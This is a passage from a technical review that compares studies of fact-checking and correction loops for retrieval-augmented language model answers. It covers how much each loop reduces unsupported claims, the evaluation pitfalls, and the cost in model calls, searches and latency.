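The chemistry and cardiology loops in the previous section corrected answers that a model had written without retrieving documents. Many systems already retrieve documents once, so their developers need to know how many more unsupported claims a loop would remove. Fewer studies measure this, and most of them report smaller gains.

### What the studies compare

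Five studies begin with an answer based on retrieved documents. Ye and colleagues compare one call to their AGREE model with up to four, and Joseph compares plain retrieval with CoVe-RAG+. Both systems search again when a claim fails. CaLM, by Hsu and colleagues, instead takes more passages from its original search results. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025) tests a loop for cancer guidelines that runs a search for every fact, then another for each fact it rewrites. *RAC* reuses the documents it already has.

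| Study | Task | Model | New evidence after a failed check | Evaluator | Single-pass | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph | Engineering questions | Mistral 7B and a Llama model | Yes | FActScore | 60.8 | 71.4 |
| Ye and colleagues | Average of five question sets | text-bison | Yes | NLI model, citation recall | 56.6% | 60.5% |
| Ye and colleagues | Average of five question sets | Llama 2 13B | Yes | NLI model, citation recall | 43.4% | 51.6% |
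| Hsu and colleagues | Ambiguous questions (ASQA) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Next passages in the ranking | NLI model, citation recall | 77.9% | 78.0% |
| Hsu and colleagues | Ambiguous questions (ASQA) | text-unicorn | Next passages in the ranking | NLI model, citation recall | 68.0% | 72.4% |
| Vladika and colleagues | Cancer guideline questions | GPT-4o | Yes | Panel of physicians | n/a | 12% better, 2% worse |
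| Vladika and colleagues | Real cancer cases | GPT-4o | Yes | One rater | n/a | 40% better, 6% worse |
| *RAC* | Biographies | GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | FActScore | 93.4 | 93.7 |

Three more studies start from answers written without retrieval. Phasook and colleagues compare VeReaFine with the same small model used alone. In *FACTCORRECTOR*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) correct a mix of Reddit answers and deliberately false answers written by a model. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) check a regenerated answer and, if it fails, switch from trusted sources to the open web.

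| Study | Task | Model | New evidence after a failed check | Evaluator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phasook and colleagues | Short clinical questions | Qwen2.5 7B | No, only before drafting | Match with reference answers | 0.168 | 0.269 |
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues | Everyday explanations | Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | The same model that checks | 78% | 97% |
| Haque and colleagues | Five question sets | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes, using the user's question | Gemma 3 27B | Preferred 65 times | Preferred 365 times |

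The largest jumps are in the second table, where the loop also gets credit for everything that retrieval contributes.

### One call against several

AGREE either answers once from five passages or answers up to four times, with new passages between calls. An NLI model called TRUE then measures citation recall.

| Questions | text-bison, one call | text-bison, up to four | Llama 2 13B, one call | Llama 2 13B, up to four |
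|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67.9% | 70.1% | 50.5% | 62.0% |
| StrategyQA | 33.4% | 39.2% | 25.5% | 30.2% |
| ASQA | 65.9% | 73.2% | 50.2% | 64.0% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 60.1% | 62.9% | 40.4% | 51.4% |
| Enterprise customer support | 55.8% | 57.2% | 50.6% | 50.4% |

On ASQA, the extra calls reduced the share of unsupported sentences from 34.1% to 26.8% with text-bison, a drop of about a fifth, and from 49.8% to 36.0% with Llama 2, a drop of just over a quarter. Averaged over all five sets, the reductions were 9% with text-bison and 14% with Llama 2. The extra calls did not reduce the share for Llama 2 on the enterprise questions, which draw on a company's private customer-service documents.

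Training the model to cite helped more than the loop did. With examples in its prompt but no such training, text-bison had a citation recall of 47.3% on ASQA. Training raised this to 65.9%, and the loop added another 7.3 points. Both models date from 2023, so these figures are out of date.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of claim-specific search. The version with more calls also uses more passages, allows more attempts at the answer, and searches on the user's question when every sentence is supported. Ye and colleagues did not run a fairer control that makes the same four calls but always searches on the user's question. The FLARE experiment described earlier kept the number of searches equal, and its whole gain came from the choice of query. But FLARE searches while drafting and does not check finished claims.

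CoVe-RAG+ is the closest match to the strict loop. It scored 71.4 on FActScore, against 60.8 for retrieval alone, so the share of unsupported facts fell from 39.2% to 28.6%, a reduction of about 27%. Joseph reports a 28% improvement in accuracy, but that figure matches the gain over Chain-of-Verification without retrieval, which scored 55.9. The gain in FActScore over retrieval alone is 17%.

This result needs replication. Joseph does not state how many questions the test used or which model produced the scores. One of the two listed models is a 65-billion-parameter Llama 2, a size Meta never released. Five mechanical engineers also rated 100 answers and gave CoVe-RAG+ 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.8 for Chain-of-Verification. They did not rate answers from retrieval alone.

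### Extra passages or a better check

Hsu and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of the check from the effect of extra computation. Their system, CaLM, checks a large model's answer against a smaller model's, using at most four calls to the large model and three to the small one. One of their baselines calls the large model ten times on the same five passages and has it pick the most consistent answer.

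With GPT-3.5 Turbo on ASQA, the ten-call method found 42.8% of the correct short answers, hardly more than the 41.9% from a single call, while CaLM found 45.0%. Repeated sampling therefore doesn't explain CaLM's gain in correct answers. The ten-call method reduced citation recall from 77.9% to 71.6%. CaLM left it almost unchanged at 78.0%, so it didn't make the answers better supported on this test. CaLM's average score rose mainly because a fluency measure went from 71.9 to 84.0.

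Citation support did improve on QAMPARI. Hsu and colleagues also tried letting the small model read everything the large model had read, instead of only the cited passages. With text-unicorn as the large model, the results were:

| Version | Answer precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 26.3% | 25.2% |
| Small model reads all the passages | 28.2% | 25.7% |
| Small model reads only the cited passages | 30.3% | 28.3% |

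Nearly all of the gain in citation recall depended on restricting the small model to the cited passages. This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that the check itself matters, because two models that read the same passages may agree sooner, which would end the loop before it reaches new passages.

The small model was also a better checker than the large one. When GPT-3.5 Turbo checked its own QAMPARI answers, the average of four scores rose from 19.8 to 22.0. With a 13-billion-parameter model as the checker, it rose to 23.7. For text-unicorn, the two options scored almost the same, at 27.2 and 27.5. A checker may catch more mistakes if it differs from the model that wrote the answer, but its smaller size could also matter. A 70-billion-parameter checker from the same family did slightly worse than the small one with both large models.

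### How much plain retrieval already achieves

The system in *RAC* splits an answer into atomic facts and labels each one true, false or not mentioned in the documents. It corrects the false ones, then revises the whole answer to match. When the draft comes from memory, the system skips the labeling and corrects every fact. The table gives FActScores for biographies. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct assigned these scores by comparing each fact with Wikipedia.

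| Model | From memory | From memory, corrected | Single-pass retrieval | Single-pass retrieval, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.9 | 88.2 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7 | 79.8 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8 | 80.0 | 90.3 | 91.2 |

Correction adds about 30 points to the three smaller models' scores when they answer from memory, but only about one point when they retrieve first. In every row, searching once before writing scores higher than correcting an answer written from memory. Reporting only the first two columns would greatly overstate the loop's benefit to a system that already retrieves.

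Even the smaller models' gains of about one point depended on a stronger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to check and correct the answers. When each model checked its own answers, Llama 2 and Mistral gained 0.5 points and Llama 3 gained nothing.

The same test included three earlier correction methods, all with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the same retrieved documents.

| Method added to single-pass retrieval | Biographies (FActScore) | TruthfulQA (accuracy) |
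|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 67.2 |
| RARR | 85.5 | 63.3 |
| CRITIC | 92.0 | 61.8 |
| EVER | 93.7 | 55.7 |
| RAC | 93.7 | 70.4 |

RARR more than doubled the share of unsupported facts in the biographies, from 6.6% to 14.5%. EVER matched RAC on the biographies but lost 11.5 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. TruthfulQA accuracy here measures whether an answer is more similar to the listed correct answers than to the incorrect ones, so a change of wording can affect it. The results are also old, and because the methods shared one set of documents, they show little about claim-specific search.

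Better documents helped more than correction did. When the researchers replaced the search results with the reference biographies, single-pass generation scored 97.6, and correction raised that to 97.8. Switching to the reference biographies thus removed almost two-thirds of the unsupported facts, while correction with the ordinary search results removed about one in twenty. A real system wouldn't have the reference biographies, but the difference suggests improving the first search before adding a loop.

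FactCorrector's results support the same conclusion. The system searches for evidence on every fact in an answer, identifies which passages support or contradict each one, and sends the facts that fail this check to an editor. One baseline in the study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues is close to single-pass generation because it rewrites the answer using passages from a search on the user's question. The table shows the share of supported facts in 200 answers.

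| Model | Original answer | Rewritten from memory | Rewritten after one search on the question | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70% | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 74% | 94% | 86% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 72% | 79% | 84% |

FactCorrector's answers score 21 points higher on average than the original answers, but only about four points higher than rewrites based on a single search. Rewriting from memory does as well on average as rewriting after a single search. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest this may be because the models saw similar Reddit discussions in training. The dataset's answers may also be unusually easy to improve because half of them are deliberately wrong.

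Good original answers leave much less room for improvement. On history questions, where at least 89% of the facts in a typical original answer already had support, FactCorrector's gains were close to zero with all four models. Most of the other methods made those answers worse.

### Cancer answers rated by people

In the study by Vladika and colleagues, people directly compared single-pass answers with corrected ones. GPT-4o answers a question from prostate and breast cancer guidelines, and the system splits the answer into individual facts, with a median of seven per answer. It retrieves new passages for each fact and labels the fact true or false. It rewrites the false facts and checks them again with new passages, for up to three rounds, then revises the full answer.

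Four physicians independently rated the answers to 60 test questions, and a fifth settled ties. They judged about seven answers (12%) better after correction and about one (2%) worse. This result is encouraging, but a difference in about eight answers is too small to estimate the benefit reliably.

The researchers also used 80 real cases from a tumor board, a meeting at which specialists plan treatment. About 32 answers (40%) improved and about five (6%) became worse. This gain was larger than in the other test, but the evaluation was weaker because only one medically trained scientist rated the cases, supervised by the doctor who had written the system's prompts.

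Removing false statements can explain only a small part of that 40%. The answers contained 519 facts, of which about 1% were hallucinated and 5% inaccurate, or roughly 31 errors in total. The checker caught about a quarter of these, so the system corrected around eight, far fewer than the 32 improved answers. The raters also counted missing information and missing context as faults, and most of the improvement probably came from filling those gaps, which is valuable to a doctor but doesn't reduce unsupported claims.

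Across all fault types, the checker found 47% of the faulty facts in the test answers and 44% in the tumor-board answers. It raised almost no false alarms in either set, which helps explain why so few answers became worse.

The study also includes a rare direct comparison between retrieving new passages for each fact and reusing those from the first search. On the questions used to tune the system, retrieving new passages gave the checker better precision and recall. This supports seeking new evidence, although the system searches on every fact, not only on those that fail the check.

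Results varied widely when other models ran the same loop on the tuning questions.

| Model | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20% | 4% |
| MedGemma 27B | 30% | 6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8% | 6% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 18% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 Medical 32B | 24% | 10% |

The loop made answers worse overall with OpenBioLLM and left them about the same overall with Qwen 3. Medical training helped in one pair of models and hurt in another, so it can't be used to predict which model will be a good checker.

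### Comparisons with a model working alone

Phasook and colleagues tested VeReaFine on 500 clinical questions. They measured how much of each reference answer the system covered and reported the 75th percentile of these scores. They also tested M1-32B, a larger medical model.

| Question type | Qwen2.5 7B alone | VeReaFine | M1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.168 | 0.269 | 0.338 |
| Explain why a given answer is wrong | 0.358 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
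| Several steps of reasoning | 0.236 | 0.394 | 0.396 |
| Find the fault in several steps | 0.387 | 0.475 | 0.387 |

On the last type of question, VeReaFine also identified 75.1% of the reasoning steps, compared with 50.8% for Qwen2.5 alone and 82.6% for M1-32B. The gains in the table range from 23% to 67%, which is substantial for a small model, though the paper's introduction reports 60% to 100%. These figures measure coverage of the expected answer, so they don't show how many unsupported claims remain. There is also no comparison with ordinary retrieval, so how much the verifier contributed is unclear.

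Haque and colleagues' system first checks whether Llama 3.1 8B seems confident in an answer from memory. If not, the system retrieves documents, filters them, writes a new answer and checks each claim. Gemma 3 27B rated the new answer better than the first in 365 of 650 cases and worse in 65, with 220 ties.

The win rate depends on how much relevant information the small model had already learned. It was 78% on precise global statistics and 50% on general questions. The highest published rate, 83.7% on questions about who held a position at a given time, excludes 64 of 150 questions because the search service's quota ran out. Counting those 64 as ties, as in the combined total, would reduce the rate to 48%.

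Searching also made some answers worse. When a question assumed that Lionel Messi had won a second World Cup, the system found accurate pages about his first win, in 2022, and wrongly confirmed a second. Haque and colleagues link about 14 of the 65 losses to accepting a false premise, and suggest testing whether a question is answerable before searching.

None of these comparisons tests a frontier model from 2026 against a single-pass retrieval baseline. Masimov and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and the chemistry study included GPT-5.5, but in both, the initial answers came from the model's memory, without retrieval. The PANINI-DR experiment described earlier is more recent than most and includes a competing method that used slightly more computation, but it measures whether final answers are correct and uses an open model from 2025.

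Older results probably overstate how much unsupported content a loop can remove from newer models' answers. Das and colleagues found that up to 9.5% of Llama 3 8B's claims about data protection law and up to 17.9% of its claims about a civil code were unsupported. GPT-5's highest rate in the same tests was 5.6%. Vladika and colleagues also ran their loop on 11 models using a separate medical benchmark, and smaller models tended to gain more. But all 11 improved significantly, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1, so the gain doesn't necessarily disappear as models get stronger.

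### Evaluators that share the checker's errors

A loop can appear nearly perfect if the same model checks the claims and grades the result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. The checker catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 45 supported claims, and the loop rewrites all 125 until the checker accepts them. If the checker then grades the answers, the measured share of unsupported claims falls from 12.5% to zero. The true share falls from 10% to 2% at best, because the 20 unsupported claims the checker missed remain in the answers.

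In their automatic evaluation of FactCorrector, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use the same assessment program, running on the same language model, to find errors and to score the final answer. The loop keeps a revision only if that score goes up, so an increase is partly built into the method. The scores also depend on the model used. For the same 200 original answers, they ranged from 62% to 78% across the four models.

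AGREE has a milder version of the problem. TRUE selected the citations in its training data and also graded its answers, so the model learned to flag the kind of sentence TRUE rejects. Ye and colleagues note that TRUE may not recognize partial support. Comparing one call with four is safer than comparing the trained and untrained models, because the same trained model wrote both sets of answers. In RAC, the checker and the grader are different versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and may miss some of the same errors. CaLM avoids a direct overlap because its check compares two models' answers, while an NLI model grades the citations.

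The measured benefit of correction can change greatly when a separate judge grades the answers. In the Leiden study, *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the benefit of deleting claims shrank from 39 points to four when the judge changed. Vladika and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade GPT-4o's answers on the tuning questions before and after correction. The correctness score stayed at 66 and the faithfulness score at 88, although the human rater had found that 20% of the answers improved and 8% became worse. An automatic judge's scores can therefore stay the same after changes that people notice, and can also rise after changes that people would reject.

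Masimov and colleagues measured the problem most clearly, because they audited their cardiology checker by hand. The checker flagged 606 claims in the drafts and 76 in the final answers, a reduction of 87%. But the previous section estimated that errors fell by less than a fifth when those the checker never flagged are included.

The loop ended with no flagged claims in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on how it searched. These rates measure agreement between the writer and the checker, and 27 of the 76 claims still flagged at the end were correct. A second model reviewed 906 of the checker's decisions and agreed with 74% of them. The kappa score for this agreement, which adjusts for chance, was 0.505, usually considered moderate.

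Human labels also miss errors. Yu (2026) reports in *RT4CHART* that a new annotation of 2,675 RAGTruth answers marked 1.68 times as many unsupported statements as the original labels. If the original labels were all correct, they covered only about 60% of these statements. This makes it more likely that some of the Leiden checker's apparent false alarms were real errors. The best evaluation would have several people judge both versions of each answer, without knowing which is which, and look for errors in claims the checker accepted.

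### Scores that improve when answers say less

Refusing to answer can lower the share of unsupported claims, just as deletion does. On FreshQA, a set of questions about current events, Haque and colleagues report that 3.5% of their system's claims lacked support. But 116 of the 150 answers were denials, which counted as having no unsupported claims. Among the 34 answers that stated facts, the rate was 15.5%. Haque and colleagues describe all 116 denials as correct, but also state that only 39% of the questions, fewer than 60, had a false or unresolved premise. The system therefore presumably failed to answer many questions that had an answer.

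Shorter answers can have the same effect without any refusal. If 5% of claims are unsupported and errors are independent, 64% of 20-claim answers contain at least one error, compared with 23% of five-claim answers. A loop that shortens answers therefore improves this measure even if it corrects nothing. But length doesn't explain every difference between systems. One of the Llama 3 systems tested by Das and colleagues wrote far fewer claims than the GPT-5 systems, but 48% of its answers about data protection law contained an unsupported claim, the highest rate on those questions.

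Human evaluators checked 30 answers corrected by FactCorrector and found that it had fixed 67.4% of the wrong facts but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones, a loss that a precision score can miss. Before correction, the answers contained an average of 2.3 wrong facts and 4.4 correct ones, so on average a revision fixed 1.6 errors and lost 1.2 correct facts. Other accurate material may have replaced some of the lost facts, because an automatic measure of coverage rose slightly on the same dataset.

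Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tested 100 true statements for which the system had both supporting and conflicting documents. A perfect corrector would have left them all unchanged. A judge found that FactCorrector preserved the meaning of 87% with Mixtral but only 60% with Llama 3.3. RAC preserved 87% and 77%, respectively. Rewriting from a single search on the question preserved 13% or fewer with every model tested, so checking each claim offers some protection against needless changes.

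Some of the gains over single-pass generation clearly didn't come from leaving content out. On ASQA, AGREE's extra calls raised the share of correct short answers from 35.7% to 39.4% with Llama 2, along with the large increase in citation recall. With text-bison, the share rose from 39.5% to 40.9%. CaLM's results on "how" and "why" questions are less clear. With text-unicorn, citation recall rose from 32.1% to 43.6%, but the share of expected points covered fell from 12.2% to 12.0%.

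## Cost in model calls, searches and waiting time

Single-pass generation takes one search and one model call. A loop also has to split the draft into claims and check each one, so even an answer with no errors takes several times as many searches and model calls.

### The cost of one answer

Suppose a draft has n claims and the checker flags a share f of them. For each flagged claim, the system searches for evidence, rewrites the claim and checks the new version. If a share q of the rewrites fail again and the limit is R rounds, the expected number of repairs, K, is:

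> K = nf × (1 + q + q² + … + q^(R−1))

The cost of the whole answer is:

> Cost = search + draft + split + n × check + K × (search + rewrite + check) + merge

Each word stands for the resources that step uses. The merge puts the repaired claims back into the text, so an answer with no flagged claims doesn't need it.

Counting each model step as one and each search as zero gives the total in model calls instead of money. An answer with seven claims then takes 12 calls if one claim fails and passes after a single repair.

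| Step | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Generate the draft | 1 |
| Split it into claims | 1 |
| Check the seven claims | 7 |
| Rewrite the flagged claim | 1 |
| Recheck it | 1 |
| Merge it into the answer | 1 |

The loop also runs two searches, one before the draft and one before the rewrite. If the seven checks run in parallel, the user waits for only six model steps in a row.

Eight of the 12 calls are checks, so the total cost depends heavily on the price of a check. If a check costs a tenth as much as each of the other calls, the total falls from 12 units to 4.8. Allowing three rounds instead of one has a smaller effect, raising the expected number of calls from 12 to 13.5 if half of all rewrites fail again.

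Regenerating the whole answer takes more model calls, because any claim may have changed. The system has to generate the answer, split it into claims and check all seven, then repeat all three steps, which takes 18 calls in total. The wait is still six steps if the checks run in parallel.

### What false alarms add

At its normal threshold, the Leiden checker described earlier flagged 27% of supported claims. The table applies that rate to answers with seven claims, assuming that the checker catches every unsupported claim and that every repair passes the first time.

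| Answer | False-alarm rate | Average model calls | Average searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven claims supported | 0% | 9 | 1 |
| All seven claims supported | 27% | 13.7 | 2.9 |
| One claim unsupported | 0% | 12 | 2 |
| One claim unsupported | 27% | 15.2 | 3.6 |

With false alarms, a fully supported answer takes more model calls and searches than a faulty one does without them. False alarms affect waiting time even more. If they are independent, 89% of fully supported answers will have at least one, and each of those answers will go through an unnecessary search, rewrite, recheck and merge. In practice, false alarms may cluster in certain answers, which would lower that percentage.

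### Measured calls and delays

*RAC* compares its own system with three earlier ones. The latency columns show the time each system takes to produce a biography, divided by the time retrieval-based generation takes without correction. In the last column, all the systems use the same model and documents.

| System | Calls to write the draft | Searches | Correction rounds | Latency | Latency, same model and documents |
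|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| CRITIC | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 8.1 |
| RARR | 1 | Questions per sentence × sentences | 1 | 70 | n/a |
| EVER | 1 per sentence | 3 per sentence | 2 | 150 | 98 |

For a ten-sentence biography, EVER makes 30 searches and RAC makes one. EVER's lower figure also comes from a faster version that writes the whole answer before correcting it.

The table understates model calls because it counts only those that write the draft. RAC also needs calls to extract the facts, check them, correct each false one and revise the answer, so an answer with one false fact takes five calls in all. RAC never searches again after a failed check, so its 3.9 is probably too low for a loop that searches again, and CRITIC's three searches may be a better guide.

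These measurements were made in 2024 on older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yan and colleagues published absolute figures from the same period for ARE, their system that searches on atomic facts. They ran ARE, RARR and CCVER, which searches with yes-or-no questions, using Llama 3 70B on four graphics processors.

| System | Seconds per answer | Model calls | Tokens | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
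| ARE | 41 | 4.7 | 5,340 | 4.77 |
| RARR | 55 | 7.1 | 7,371 | 5.93 |
| CCVER | 87 | 9 | 9,711 | 7 |

ARE is faster mainly because the number of facts it splits an answer into is smaller than the number of questions the other systems write. But its count of model calls looks too low. ARE checks each fact after each search, so 4.77 searches should lead to about as many checks, plus the calls that write the draft and reassemble the answer. All three systems take 8 to 10 seconds per counted call, which is far too slow for a chat service.

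More recent figures give the price of a single check. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested how well language models spot false bibliographic references. Each judgment is a short call much like an entailment check, although the models judge whether a reference is genuine and correct rather than whether a passage supports a claim. The dollar figures are estimated from list prices and assume 600 input tokens and 80 output tokens, except in the last row, which uses the total tokens recorded in the test. A check that reads several long passages would cost more.

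| Checker | Median seconds | Slowest 10% take at least | Dollars per 1,000 checks | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.55 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.00 | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.2 | 17.6 | 0.17 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 3.00 | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 9.2 | 19.3 | 5.61 | 48% |

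At these prices, seven checks with GPT-5.4 cost about one cent, or roughly $11,000 for a million answers. Qwen3-235B costs about a ninth as much per check but raises more than twice as many false alarms. When all the references are correct, GPT-5.4 is cheaper overall if a needless repair costs more than about half a cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash is cheap and raises few false alarms, but it missed half of the false references.

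Token counts can also mislead. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateRAG*, combine the tokens used by models of different sizes into one figure:

> Reader-equivalent tokens = answering-model tokens + 8/14 × (helper-model tokens + indexing tokens)

The answering model has 14 billion parameters and the helper has about 57% as many, so each helper token counts as 0.57 of an answering-model token. On HotpotQA, plain retrieval used 900 weighted tokens per question, while ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching, used 1,850. The same weighting could be used to estimate the compute for a loop with a small checker, but it counts tokens read and tokens written equally.

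A model usually reads much faster than it writes, because it can process a whole passage at once but has to write one token at a time. On 100 HotpotQA questions, Roh and Han's stopping method, HALT, cut the average time from 47.4 to 40.6 seconds, or to 30.9 seconds when it took the required facts from the dataset's annotations. Its small checker took only 5% to 7% of the total time. But the checker reads so much text that, across their tests, HALT used about 5,000 to 8,500 more tokens per question than it saved.

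### Paying only when a check fails

Polat and colleagues give the clearest account of the resources used to correct flagged answers. The table covers the 6,336 answers each method produced in their chemistry study.

| Method | Calls per answer | Searches per 100 prompts | Estimated cost | Estimated minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | $26 | 11 |
| Retrieval on every prompt | 1 | 100 | $26 | 11 |
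| Correction on a flag | 1.75 | 17 | $46 | 20 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 0 | $79 | 34 |
| Best of eight samples | 8 | 0 | $212 | 92 |

Polat and colleagues measured the number of calls and the flag rates, but calculated dollars and minutes by assigning every call the same price and duration. Retrieval on every prompt therefore appears no slower or more expensive than no retrieval, although it adds a lookup and more text for the model to process.

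Correction triggered by a flag made 75 extra model calls per 100 prompts, though only 17 of those prompts were flagged. That is more than four extra calls per flagged prompt, probably because some claims took several attempts. A developer who budgeted one extra call per flag would seriously underestimate the number of calls.

The study also reports "3.2 times fewer" retrievals for molecular formulas alone. The checker flagged 31.5% of those prompts, so the loop made 31.5 lookups per 100 prompts, compared with 100 if it had retrieved for every prompt. This figure measures lookups, not model calls, money or time. Across all types of fact, the loop made 17 lookups per 100 prompts, or 5.9 times fewer.

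A larger reduction isn't necessarily better, because it can come partly from missed errors. This happened with formation energies, where the reduction was 6.2-fold because the checker flagged only 16% of prompts. About 31% of the stated energies were wrong, and the checker caught few of them.

### Average delay, worst-case delay and streaming

An answer that passes its first check takes three model steps (generate, split and check). One repair round brings the total to six steps, and three rounds bring it to ten, with four searches. If 60% of answers pass the first check, 30% need one round and 10% need three, the average is 4.6 steps, but one user in ten still waits for ten steps.

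The number of searches ARE makes can also vary widely. Its algorithm allows up to four rounds of checking per fact, and each round can trigger another search. An answer with five facts could therefore need as many as 25 searches, although the average was fewer than five.

Running checks in parallel saves less time than the median check time suggests, because the system must wait for the slowest check. If each check independently has a 10% chance of being slow, there is a 52% chance that at least one of seven will be. In Kim and colleagues' figures, a single check with Qwen3-235B usually takes about five seconds, but seven parallel checks would take more than 17 seconds about half the time. The same seven checks would take about three seconds with GPT-5.4, so steady response times can matter more than a low median.

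Limits on rounds and calls bound the worst case. In their main tests, Niu and colleagues allow two rounds of retrieval and 12 calls to helper models, including retries. When these run out, their system normally answers from the evidence it has already accepted. A service that promises a response time also needs a limit in seconds, because one stalled search can take longer than several ordinary rounds.

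The delay feels even longer because a loop usually can't stream its answer. Chat services normally show text as the model writes it, so a user may start reading after one second even if the full answer takes ten. If a loop takes 3.9 times as long and shows nothing until it finishes, that user would wait 39 seconds for the first word.

A system could show the draft immediately and correct it later, but a reader may copy or act on a false date before the correction appears. Releasing each sentence once it passes verification, as EVER's design allows, would restore some streaming, but EVER was the slowest system in RAC's comparison. The delay matters little for a report that someone will read the next morning.

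### Ways to reduce the cost

A cheap checker can handle the easy cases and pass the rest to a more expensive one. In one test by Kim and colleagues, a program that looks up references in databases settled 882 of 1,119 entries. It passed the other 237 (21%) to a language model that could make up to five tool calls. If those entries cost the same as the average for GPT-5.1 with database searches, the total cost would fall from $5.61 to about $1.19 per 1,000 entries. They are probably harder than average, so the real saving may be smaller.

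The two-stage system also wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine references, compared with 43% to 48% when models with search tools checked every entry. But Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, and they treat its results as an upper limit. The method also depends on how well the first checker identifies its own uncertain verdicts, because an error it accepts with high confidence never reaches the second checker.

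The chemistry system likewise starts with the test that needs the least computation. Simple format checks settled 41% of the checkable claims, and looking up a compound's identity settled another 49%. Only 10% needed a table of measured or calculated properties, and none needed the slow physics simulation kept in reserve. Ordinary prose has few claims that a format check can settle, but a program could still confirm an exact quotation without calling a model.

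Batching puts several claims into one prompt. RAC's checker receives the passages and the whole list of facts, then returns one label for each fact. In the seven-claim example, this would replace seven calls with one and cut the total from 12 to six. If the evidence is 1,000 tokens long, batching also cuts the evidence tokens processed from 7,000 to 1,000. A verdict on one claim may influence the next, so a developer should compare batched and separate verdicts before switching.

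Caching avoids repeating work. If every check starts with the same passages and ends with a different claim, a server can process the passages once and reuse the result. The loop can also keep its verdicts between rounds, as HALT does. The system built by Niu and colleagues can store search records and summaries for later questions. Stored results need an expiry date, though, or the loop will keep approving claims based on documents that have since changed.

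Another option is to check only the claims most likely to be wrong or to cause harm. In the example, if four of the seven claims had names, dates or figures and the system checked only those, it would make nine calls instead of 12. But it would miss other kinds of errors, such as the changes in the strength of medical recommendations found in the cardiology study. The model's own confidence isn't a reliable guide to which claims to skip. In the chemistry tests, confidence differed from accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average.

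A system can also skip checking claims that don't affect the answer. In an audit of the chemistry calculations, nearly all the flags concerned such claims, so checking only the facts used in the final calculation would have avoided most of the repairs.

### Spending the same budget elsewhere

Improving the first search can take almost no extra computation. RAC's system discards search results that don't mention the person being written about, which takes no model call. On biographies by GPT-3.5 Turbo, this filter raised the factuality score from 93.1 to 93.4. Adding the correction step raised it to 93.6 and took 3.9 times as long. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance, but the filter is clearly more efficient.

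The chemistry study gives a stronger example. When the system looked up each molecule before the model answered, 0.2% of the stated formulas were wrong, compared with about 4% when it corrected answers only after they were flagged. Looking up every molecule first took one model call and one lookup per prompt. The loop made fewer lookups but more model calls, and a lookup in a free database normally costs less than a model call. The comparison somewhat favors looking molecules up first, because the lookups and the answer key used the same database.

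Searching first left the error rate for formation energies at about a third, because the lookup usually found no value. Here, best-of-eight sampling was slightly more accurate than correcting flagged answers (21% of stated values were wrong, compared with 24%), but it took more than four times as many calls.

The other alternative to the loop is a stronger model. Qwen3-235B with the loop and GPT-5.5 without it each got about 1% of formulas wrong. Kim and colleagues don't give a price for GPT-5.5, but they put GPT-5.4 at about nine times the cost of Qwen3-235B per call. If the same ratio held for GPT-5.5, 1.75 Qwen3-235B calls per answer would cost about a fifth as much as one GPT-5.5 call, and even five would cost less.

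Across all types of fact, Qwen3-235B made 131 errors without correction and GPT-5.5 made 18. The loop removed a net 59 of Qwen3-235B's errors in formulas and formation energies, which would leave it with about 70, still roughly four times as many as GPT-5.5. The weaker model with a loop is the cheaper choice for facts that can be looked up in a database, but across a wider range of questions, the stronger model makes fewer errors and answers in a single step.
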